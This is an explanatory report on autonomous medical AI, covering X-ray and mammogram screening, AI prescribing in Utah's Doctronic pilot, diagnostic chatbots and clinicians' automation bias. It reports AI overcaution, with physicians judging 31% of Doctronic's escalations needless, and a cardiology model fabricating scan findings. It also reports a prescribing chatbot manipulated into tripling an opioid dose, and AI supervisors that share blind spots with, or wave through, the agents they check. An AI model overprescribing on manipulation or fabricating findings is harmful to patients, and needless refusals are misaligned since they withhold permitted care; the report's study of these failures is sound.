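Most screening X-rays are normal, so software that could clear them without a radiologist would leave radiologists with only the rest. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such software and concluded that it is ready for clinical practice. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% and pooled specificity was 94.8%, but the uncertainty range for specificity was 53.0% to 99.7%, and only two of the studies were prospective.

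The largest prospective study, by the review's lead author, covered 575,549 X-rays in Russia, and the software cleared 55% of them. The review's table lists 290 wrongly cleared X-rays and no false alarms, which would mean that all 260,058 X-rays the software did not clear were abnormal. That is 45% of the total, although the review's introduction gives the usual share of abnormal X-rays as 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that someone counted every uncleared X-ray as a correct alarm, in which case the perfect specificity is an artefact.

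The share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal is a more useful measure, but it can also mislead. In the Russian study, about one cleared X-ray in 1,100 was abnormal. An Indian study of about a million X-rays had nearly the same rate, one in 1,000, yet its software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays (sensitivity 66.7%). Disease was so rare in that population that even poor software would seldom be wrong when it cleared someone. A hospital therefore needs to know what share of its sick patients the software would wrongly clear, as well as how often a "normal" report is wrong.

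*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that software tuned to work alone has reached sensitivities above 99%, but with specificities between 28% and 67%. At 28%, radiologists would still read 72 of every 100 normal X-rays. Results are worse in hospitals than in general screening. Specificity was about 70% across the hospital studies in Vasilev and colleagues' review.

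Nash and colleagues add that the studies define "normal" differently. Some count an old scar or a healed operation as normal and others do not, so their error rates are not comparable. A report can also describe the image correctly but be wrong for the patient. A clear X-ray does not rule out cancer in a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight. A radiologist who had read the request might recommend a CT scan, but software given only the image would lack the information to do so.

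### Mammograms with fewer readers

The strongest evidence for reducing review comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. It sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, who could also see the software's markings. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group, with no more false alarms than in the group with two readers and no AI, where it detected 73.8%. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

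The other cancers were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. They were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Together, these figures imply that for every 100 interval cancers in the control group, screening found about 282 cancers in that group and about 363 in the AI group. AI-supported screening therefore found about 81 more cancers, but there were only about 12 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 69 or so extra cancers would probably have caused trouble later, and some may never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure deaths.

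A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial supports removing the second reader but does not show what would happen if no radiologist read them.

### An algorithm that prescribes

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, which Chen and colleagues (2025) conducted in China. The trial used an algorithm called daGOAT to help prevent graft-versus-host disease, in which a donor's immune cells attack the patient's body after a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. The algorithm tracked more than 140 clinical measurements and prescribed a preventive drug to patients it classified as high-risk.

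Physicians could change or refuse the AI's prescription. *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026), whose first author led the trial, reports that most let the AI prescribe. This is hard to interpret because physicians would accept most prescriptions either if the algorithm chose well or if they had stopped checking.

The Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital's protocol, *A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, also had no control group, as it applied the algorithm to every patient. If fewer patients developed the disease than in earlier years, the reason could be the drug, better general care or healthier patients rather than the algorithm.

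A randomised trial with 438 patients was due to start in June 2026 and reach its main result in December 2027, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026). In one group, the dose of the drug ruxolitinib depends on the algorithm's prediction, and low-risk patients receive none. The control group gets standard prevention without ruxolitinib. This will be a fair test of the algorithm and the drug together. But if the first group does better, the improvement may come from the drug rather than the algorithm, and physicians choosing patients themselves might have done just as well. Separating the algorithm's effect from the drug's would take a third group in which physicians decide who gets ruxolitinib.

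### Conversations with patients

Most tests of AI systems that question patients and suggest diagnoses have used written cases or actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested one on real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted by text with AMIE, Google's system, before their visits. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk.

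Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. They stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE after it treated a past operation as upcoming. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many patients in a national service. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, though two patients' excluded problems emerged only after they started chatting.

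Eight weeks later, a panel determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. For the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, AMIE had included that diagnosis in its suggestions in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. In about half of the cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel's answer rested on clinical judgement. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, and most of those who answered a survey had read AMIE's transcript first. AMIE's plans were kept in a research file and never reached a patient.

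AI does better in tests that involve only text. The *Nature Medicine* commentary *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight recent comparisons, and AI outscored the physicians in all of them. In one, physicians and AI treated actors playing patients in 100 multi-visit scenarios by text chat. Reviewers found the first visit's plan appropriate in 95% of the AI's cases and 72% of the physicians'. Physicians do not normally work by text chat, which may have held them back. Another comparison used records from 76 real emergency patients. From the information available at triage, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians.

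With sound and video, the order has so far been reversed. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a study of 120 telehealth encounters, primary care physicians matched or beat an AI "co-clinician" in every domain. The physicians scored 84% on possible diagnoses and 90% on management plans, compared with 73% and 82% for the AI. The widest gaps were in empathy, checking that the patient had understood, and taking a thorough history. Each group had only 30 encounters, so the diagnostic gap could be due to chance. A thorough history matters more for an autonomous system than for an assistant, because no one will later ask the questions that were missed.

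### Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians catch AI errors in a 2025 study in Pakistan. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

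Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average that includes the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

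However, the comparison group had correct advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed AI is worse than no AI. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who also worked without AI. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own. The review also finds that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

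Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

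All of these experiments had far higher error rates than a working product should have. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but a reviewer who has approved 300 correct renewals in a row may be less likely to notice the next bad one. Evidence from actual care is older and somewhat more encouraging. According to *Black Box Warning*, when software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians corrected most of the errors but accepted a quarter of them. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners.

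Specialists can be better at catching errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE. They found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, such as a feature of a heart scan that nobody had recorded. Cardiologists using AMIE caught most of these and made fewer errors overall than cardiologists without it. This is evidence that AMIE improved the cardiologists' work. It is weaker evidence that their review improved AMIE's output, because the trial did not test AMIE alone.

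### Is the pair better than the AI alone?

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which worries Emanuel and his co-authors. The *Nature Medicine* commentary collects the results of three randomised studies, two by Goh and colleagues and one by McDuff and colleagues, that scored clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone on written cases.

| Study | Task | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
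|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh 2025 | Choosing treatment and next steps, five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff 2025 | Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 difficult published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Physicians working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the three studies, and the models involved are now several generations old. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how, in the first study, access to GPT-4 barely changed the physicians' scores or the time they took. But these physicians were solving cases with GPT-4 available to consult, and they may have asked it the wrong question or ignored its reply. Physicians in Utah's pilot have the different task of approving or rejecting a finished decision.

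The 2026 randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found the opposite. Students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the model alone, so less expert users can still improve on the model's accuracy.

Whether human review helps depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how many of its correct decisions the reviewer overturns. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct decisions. If the software is right in 80 of 100 cases, the reviewer fixes ten errors and introduces four, which raises the number of correct decisions to 86. If the software is right in 92 cases, the same reviewer fixes four errors and introduces four or five, so the number of correct decisions falls slightly on average. Review would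 still be worthwhile in the second case if the errors it fixed were dangerous and the ones it introduced were trivial.

As software improves, a reviewer who works from the same information has less to add, but one who finds new information can still be valuable. In Doctronic's study, a clinician treated a woman's sore throat differently because her daughter had a strep infection, which was not in the software's note. A physician who only read the note before approving it would not have known about the infection.

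## What can replace a clinician's review of every case?

A physician who approves decisions after reading only the software's notes may correct few errors, but removing the physician leaves nobody to stop the errors that remain. A deployer, the organisation that uses the product on patients, can partly replace the physician's review. It can restrict what the software does, forbid some actions outright, have the software hand over doubtful cases, check a sample afterwards, watch for deterioration and shut the service down. Each safeguard misses errors that another might catch, so a deployer needs several.

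### Narrow tasks and hard stops

The simplest safeguard is a short list of permitted actions. Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its formulary for safety reasons, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. People can then judge each drug once, in advance, instead of judging every renewal. Testing is also more manageable, since investigators can examine 191 kinds of renewal far more thoroughly than everything a doctor might prescribe. But a drug that suits most patients can still harm one of them. Lists also tend to grow. Pavelle hopes to add diabetes drugs and other injectables once the system has proved safe, but a good record with tablets would be weak evidence that it can renew injectables safely.

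Hard stops catch some of the exceptions, even when the software reports high confidence in a wrong answer. Atman Health, a Boston company, is developing heart failure management software that relies almost entirely on fixed rules. A language model talks to patients and reads their records, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 fixed criteria makes the clinical decisions, according to Atman Health (2026). This separation should also help against manipulation. In the Los Angeles Times, Zikry mentions researchers who got an AI prescribing service to triple an opioid dose. A dose limit enforced outside the language model applies no matter what someone gets the chatbot to say.

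Rules cover only the dangers someone foresaw, and they work reliably only if the data is correct. If the language model misreads a potassium level of 5.9 as 3.9, a rule that forbids a drug when potassium is above 5.5 will let the prescription through. Missing data needs a separate rule, because software that treats "no recent kidney test" as "no kidney problem" will pass patients whose kidney function nobody has recently checked.

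### When should the software hand over a case?

Escalation can catch dangers that no rule anticipated, as long as the software's confidence falls when it should. The point at which it should hand over a case follows from a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is harmfully wrong, *H* the cost of the harm and *C* the cost of a clinician's review. Leaving the decision to the software has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. The software should therefore escalate when

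*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

If a harmful error is 50 times as bad as the burden of a review, the threshold for sending a case to a clinician is a 1/50, or 2%, chance of such an error. For an acne cream whose errors are 5 times as bad as a review, the threshold would be 20%, and for a blood thinner whose errors are 500 times as bad, it would be 0.2%. With a single threshold for a whole formulary, clinicians would review too many acne cream prescriptions or too few blood thinner prescriptions.

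The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who catches only half of errors prevents half as much harm, so the escalation threshold doubles to 4%. When reviewers perform poorly, giving them more information or taking the decision away from the software altogether is better than escalating fewer cases.

The rule also requires well-calibrated risk estimates. If the software estimates a 2% risk for a case when the true risk is 6%, the expected loss is 0.06 × 50 = 3, three times the cost of a review. The software still does not escalate the case, because its estimate does not exceed the threshold. Over 1,000 such cases, the deployer would expect 20 harmful errors but get 60.

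Good calibration on average is not enough either. If 900 ordinary patients each had a true risk of 1% and 100 unusual patients each had a true risk of 11%, the whole group would be expected to suffer 20 harmful errors. Software that rated all 1,000 at 2% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would escalate none of them, even though each unusual patient carries an expected loss of 5.5. Deployers therefore have to check calibration separately for different kinds of patient, especially those who are rare in the training data.

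Software can also be too cautious, but this is hard to recognise. In the Utah pilot, physicians judged 31% of Doctronic's clinical escalations overly cautious, and the company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. However, even a sound rule produces many escalations that look needless. If the threshold for escalation is a 2% chance of going wrong, about 49 of every 50 borderline cases that reach a clinician will turn out to have been fine. Before loosening the threshold, the company would need to know how often the newly approved cases would go wrong.

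### What prescribers want from such a system

LaRocco and colleagues argued in June 2026 that autonomous prescribing is safe only if the software meets three technical conditions. It must have calibrated confidence and refuse to act when that confidence is low. When it escalates a case, it must show why it is uncertain. It must also keep a traceable record of the reasoning and confidence behind each decision, because an auditor cannot judge one patient's prescription from average accuracy figures published at release.

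The second condition separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from gaps in the training data. A patient with a rare metabolic disorder may resemble almost nobody in that data, and more data about such patients would help. The other comes from ambiguous cases, in which the evidence supports two drugs about equally and more training data would not settle the choice. LaRocco and colleagues would show the clinician the competing options in an ambiguous case. Where the training data has a gap, they would show only the patient's data, because the software has no tested basis for a recommendation and the clinician might accept one anyway out of automation bias.

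In a survey of 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs if the patient was not medically complex, and 14% if the patient was. It was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for new prescriptions of any kind.

When asked how much calibrated escalation affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. The question had no option for people who would refuse AI prescribing even with escalation, and this answer was the closest to their view. The result therefore shows that most respondents consider escalation necessary, but not how many consider it sufficient.

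The respondents also rated the safety of two systems against one that never escalates, on a five-point scale where 3 meant "about the same". The calibrated system averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so on average they thought badly calibrated escalation was less safe than none. They could be right if people relax because they believe a safeguard is working. However, the labels "calibrated" and "uncalibrated" may have suggested the answer. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set the escalation threshold. Most preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several stakeholders.

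The responses supported the distinction between kinds of uncertainty fairly well. In the ambiguous case, 71.0% of respondents wanted to see competing options and 15.3% wanted the patient's data alone. When the training data included few similar patients, 36.9% wanted options and 46.9% wanted the patient's data alone, a clear shift but not a majority.

The last questions were about who was responsible for a serious drug reaction in a hypothetical case. Respondents blamed organisations more than individuals in all four versions of the case. The gap was narrowest when the AI had escalated with low confidence and a clinician had agreed with its choice. LaRocco and colleagues interpret this as clinicians accepting more responsibility when the system is transparent. But in the versions with transparency, a clinician had also reviewed and approved the prescription, which would make most people blame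 that clinician more even without the transparency.

Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that people with negative views were somewhat overrepresented. One respondent wrote that clinicians who sign off refills also notice which patients are overdue for an appointment. They lose that chance when the requests stop reaching them, and no confidence score would solve this problem.

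### Do the conditions remove the autonomy?

LaRocco and colleagues claim that a system meeting their conditions would resemble heavily supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent. That depends on how many cases the system escalates. If it escalates 50 of 1,000 renewals, it still handles the other 950 autonomously. The explanation of uncertainty is useful only in the 50 escalated cases, and the records are useful only after the system has acted.

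The claim is much stronger for difficult tasks. When software starts patients with several diseases on new drugs, its true risk of harmful error may seldom fall below 2%. If so, nearly every case would go to a clinician. Under these conditions, software would keep most of its autonomy in easy tasks but little in hard ones, which roughly matches the pattern of support in the survey.

LaRocco and colleagues also consider the objection that confidence scores may be unstable in real clinics, and that a narrow scope and conservative design could make these systems safe without them. They reply that software with the authority to prescribe still needs some signal for each decision. The objection is fairly persuasive for grading eye photographs, a task so uniform that the average error rate provides much of the information a score would. It is less persuasive for prescription renewals, because the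 same drug can be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another.

### What a sample can find

Escalation misses errors that the software makes with high confidence, so someone has to check decisions it did not flag. Suppose that two of 1,000 decisions are harmfully wrong and clinicians check a random 10%, as Doctronic plans to do in a later phase. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the errors is only about 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). To raise that chance to 95%, clinicians would have to check about 780 of the 1,000 decisions, which would save little work compared with checking them all.

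A clean sample is also weak evidence of safety. If all 100 checked decisions are sound, the full 1,000 could still include nearly 30 harmful errors. Repeated sampling helps, but slowly. If the system made two harmful errors a month and reviewers checked a fresh 10% of decisions each month, they would need 15 months to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. By then, about 30 patients would have been exposed to harmful errors.

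Clinicians can find more errors with the same effort by checking riskier cases, such as those involving blood thinners or conflicting patient records. In the following example, 100 of the 1,000 decisions look high-risk and clinicians have time to check 100. The figures are the chances that the checked decisions include at least one of the two errors.

| Location of the two errors | 100 at random | All 100 high-risk | 60 high-risk, 40 random from the rest |
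|---|---|---|---|
| Both among the high-risk decisions | 19% | 100% | 84% |
| One in each group | 19% | 100% | 62% |
| Both among the rest | 19% | 0% | 9% |

Checking only the decisions rated high-risk works very well when the errors are among them, but if the errors are elsewhere, clinicians would go on finding nothing for years. A mixed sample, which also includes decisions rated lower-risk, catches fewer errors when the rating is right but gives clinicians a chance to discover that it is wrong.

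*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends random review of unflagged cases. It recommends analysing targeted high-risk samples separately, because pooling the two would make the service look more dangerous than it is. It also recommends hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers to guard against automation bias.

### Drift and shutdown

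A system that was safe at launch may not stay safe. Its performance can drift when the developer updates the model, when a clinic starts to serve older patients or when a hospital changes the layout of its records. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose detecting this drift with cumulative-sum charts, which add up small departures from normal and signal a problem when the total crosses a set limit.

For example, suppose reviewers normally disagree with three of the 100 renewals they sample each week. Every week, the deployer adds the number of disagreements to a running total and subtracts four, one more than usual, to allow for some random variation. It resets a negative total to zero and investigates if the total passes six. Weekly counts of 3, 5, 6, 5 and 7 give totals of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7, so it investigates in the fifth week, although no single week looked especially bad.

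Rare harms are much harder to track. If harmful errors doubled from two to four per 1,000 cases, the average number in a weekly sample of 100 would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and it might take months to detect the change. Deployers have to rely on more common signals, such as any disagreement, pharmacists' queries or the share of cases escalated. These can be ambiguous. A fall in escalations may mean that the software has improved or that it has become overconfident.

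An alarm is also of little use if nobody has decided beforehand how to respond, because by the time it sounds the company has revenue to lose and patients who rely on the service. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose setting criteria in advance and reversing a deployment whenever clinical performance falls short of them. An expiry date is a cruder safeguard. The agreement with Doctronic published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) lasts 12 months, so the permission ends unless somebody makes a case for renewing it.

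A deployer needs staff to shut software down safely. If the software handles 1,000 renewals a week and each would take a clinician ten minutes, stopping it creates about 167 hours of weekly work, enough for four full-time clinicians. A deployer that has let those clinicians go will be strongly tempted to keep a faulty service running. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want deployers to verify the fallback before release.

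### One AI supervising another

Unlike a reviewer who samples cases, software could check every decision at little cost. The largest attempt to build such software is a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). ARPA-H asks for two systems in its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026). A clinical agent would manage patients with heart failure or a past heart attack, including changes to their prescriptions. A supervisory agent would assess the risk and uncertainty of each output, then either let it proceed or send it to a clinician. It could also force the clinical agent into a safe mode. The stated aim is to remove the need for clinicians to approve outputs before they take effect, and ARPA-H tells applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it prefers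 more automation for both agents.

Under ARPA-H's targets, by the end of the second year the clinical agent's serious error rate should be below 3%, and the supervisor should judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. A supervisor could meet the second target without catching any errors. If 3% of decisions are seriously wrong, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. An evaluator could prevent this by adding extra errors to the test, but the targets include no separate figure for missed errors.

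A supervisor that caught 95% of serious errors and wrongly flagged 5% of sound decisions would be impressive. In 1,000 decisions with 30 serious errors, it would miss one or two, and clinicians would have to review only about 77 cases.

None of this has been tested on patients. *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* (Hughes, 2026) reported the awards in September. According to ARPA-H, Stanford University will build the supervisor, which will filter out unusual outputs, apply fixed rules and then use an AI auditor to investigate further. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. The first formal evaluation starts nine months in and uses synthetic patients. Randomised comparisons with usual care start only after two years.

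*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Duke University, relies more heavily on fixed rules. It describes a layer of software between an AI agent and the hospital's systems. When the agent proposes an action, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility, the software checks whether the agent has permission, whether each claim has a source, whether the action follows policy, whether anything is missing and whether a named person is accountable. It then approves the action, returns it for revision, or blocks and escalates it. If warning signs accumulate, a "circuit breaker" automatically reduces what the agent may do alone, and a kill switch can stop a whole type of task. The software also raises an alarm if approvals reach 100% without a recent change of policy, because the checks may have stopped working.

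Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard by planting faults in proposed actions, such as an invented policy or an out-of-date patient record. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic patients' cases and 87.4% of 500 in cases based on real hospital records. The checks took about a tenth of a second. But the researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so the test could not reveal dangers that those rules don't cover. No proposed action reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms. There is therefore no evidence yet that ClinGuard lets sound actions through. It has not run in live care, though a trial at Duke is planned. Three of its developers have applied for a patent.

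ClinGuard also has a narrower scope than ADVOCATE. It allows independent action only for low-risk administrative tasks and keeps high-risk clinical orders as drafts until a clinician signs them. Even if it works for supervising administrative tasks, its use for prescribing will need separate evidence.

### Could both systems fail together?

A supervisor that misses 5% of errors in general may miss a much larger share of the errors made by an AI similar to it. In the earlier example, the clinical agent made 30 serious errors per 1,000 decisions, and one or two got past the supervisor. If shared blind spots led the supervisor to miss half of the 30, 15 would get through.

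Research on general-purpose models suggests that an AI supervisor could realistically share the errors of the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Using a different type of supervisor may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

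Abou Mrad and colleagues collect medical evidence that also casts doubt on AI supervision. In one evaluation of software for children's care, AI judges asked to pass or fail answers passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. In another study, AI judges could barely tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. An AI supervisor with that weakness might approve a renewal even though the chatbot had never asked about pregnancy.

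ARPA-H addresses part of the problem by requiring the two agents to be technically independent. But it rules out building a new foundation model, the general-purpose AI underneath a product, so both teams will start from existing ones. They will also draw on records from the same health systems. And if developers use the supervisor's scores to improve the clinical agent, that agent may make more of the errors the supervisor overlooks.

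Fixed rules are less likely to miss the same errors a language model misses, which is the best argument for ClinGuard's design and for the rule-based stage in Stanford's. But rules don't help when they and the model rely on the same wrong medication list. A supervisor with a separate source of information, such as a pharmacy's dispensing record or a call to the patient, could catch errors that rereading the same file would miss.

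Clinicians would still have to measure how often the pair fails. To be 95% confident that fewer than two in every 1,000 approved decisions are seriously wrong, they would need to check about 1,500 randomly chosen approved decisions and find no serious errors. At six minutes each, the checks would take 150 hours, and clinicians would have reason to repeat them after a major update to either system.

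## What has Utah's staged removal of physician review shown?

Utah's prescribing pilots include several of these safeguards in their contracts and remove physician review in stages. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the first stage, in which a physician still approves every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

### What the state promises

A regulatory mitigation agreement is much narrower than a medical licence. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it suspend named rules for companies whose products existing law might forbid. Under Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation eligibility requirements*, an applicant must offer consumers potentially substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks, have a plan to monitor and reduce those risks, and limit the test's size accordingly. If a company breaks its agreement, Utah Code's *Regulatory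 mitigation agreements* lets the state remove it immediately and apply the usual civil and criminal penalties.

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025. According to the text published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal, as long as Doctronic follows the plan attached to the contract. All other laws still apply, including federal law, which may require separate permission for the software. Injured patients can still sue. Doctronic must report each month how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed and what patients complained about. Either the company or the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026 unless the state granted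 the one extension the contract allows, of up to a year.

### How Doctronic's software reaches a decision

Before it asks any questions, the software checks the patient's identity, pill bottle and pharmacy records. If it cannot match the name on the label to the patient, or cannot read the prescription, it refuses the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of sending the case to a physician.

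The system's questions cover the drug and the patient's health, including allergies and recent laboratory tests, and it compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It must escalate when information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may have a drug-related complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

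The formulary attached to the agreement has 192 entries, ranging from vitamin E and laxatives to apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and flecainide, which controls irregular heartbeats. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but acknowledged that recent kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. A good record built mainly on vitamins and allergy tablets would provide little evidence about drugs like these.

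### How many cases must a physician approve first?

Under the agreement, physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and a spokesperson for the state's Department of Commerce told MedPage Today (2026) the same. The contract counts total patients, not prescriptions in each class, but the AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the spokesperson may have been describing a later change. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a 10% sample, although the contract has physicians reviewing every case in that phase.

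The two counts give very different protection. The formulary has nine drug classes, so counting by class would require 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, including 250 for drugs that prevent clots. Counting 250 patients in total gives about 1.3 patients per drug if each patient renews one. If 4% of those patients took a drug that prevents clots, physicians would review only ten such renewals before the software began to issue them on its own. Even if all ten were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

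The agreement also lists what Doctronic will measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no figure that the software must reach before the next phase begins. One of the measures, the share of requests that the software approves, would rise if the software began approving requests it should not.

### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software escalated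 the 28% of cases in which it did not recommend renewal, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the first phase ends after 250 patients in total, the figures probably come from fewer than that. If physicians reviewed 150 recommended renewals, for example, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

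The 97% figure overstates physicians' agreement with the software, because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned and so could only raise the agreement rate. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91, and the second approved six of the other nine. If an equally strict second physician had reviewed all 100, they would also have questioned about six of the 91 that the first approved. Both physicians would then have approved about 85, only one would have approved 12, and neither would have approved three.

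On that assumption, two physicians would reach the same verdict in 88 of 100 cases, while a physician and the software would agree in 91. This fits the AI office's claim, in a presentation titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. The result favours the software, since it could not be expected to agree perfectly with physicians who disagree among themselves. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were checking a recommendation already made, using the information the software had gathered.

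The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also described the software as generally overcautious. For every 100 requests, physicians thought about nine escalations unnecessary, while the first physician wanted more information before six or seven of the renewals that the software recommended. The software therefore erred on the side of caution by a fairly small margin. Without prior review, those six or seven renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Most would probably have done no harm, since the second physician usually approved them. The office's status report, after about three months, added that Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst.

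By then, with physicians approving every renewal, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. But the contract requires Doctronic to report only the harms it learns of. A patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell Doctronic, which renewed the prescription two months earlier.

The office had no robust evidence of benefits either, because it had put off measuring most outcomes until later phases. The office and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle both cite an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, but the pilot has not yet shown that people who use the chatbot miss fewer doses.

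AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the office had begun an independent evaluation by June and that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. These may provide better evidence than the results published so far, which Doctronic's own physicians supplied.

Physicians were apparently still approving every renewal in October. If the reason is low demand and this phase covers 250 patients in total, the service needs more than seven months to reach 250 patients. At that rate, the second phase could take more than two years to reach another 1,000, which is longer than the contract can last, even with its extension.

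### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

In its proposal, Doctronic committed to sharing its benchmark results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. But the board heard about the pilot only after it launched. Its chair, family physician Alan Smith, told AP that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news.

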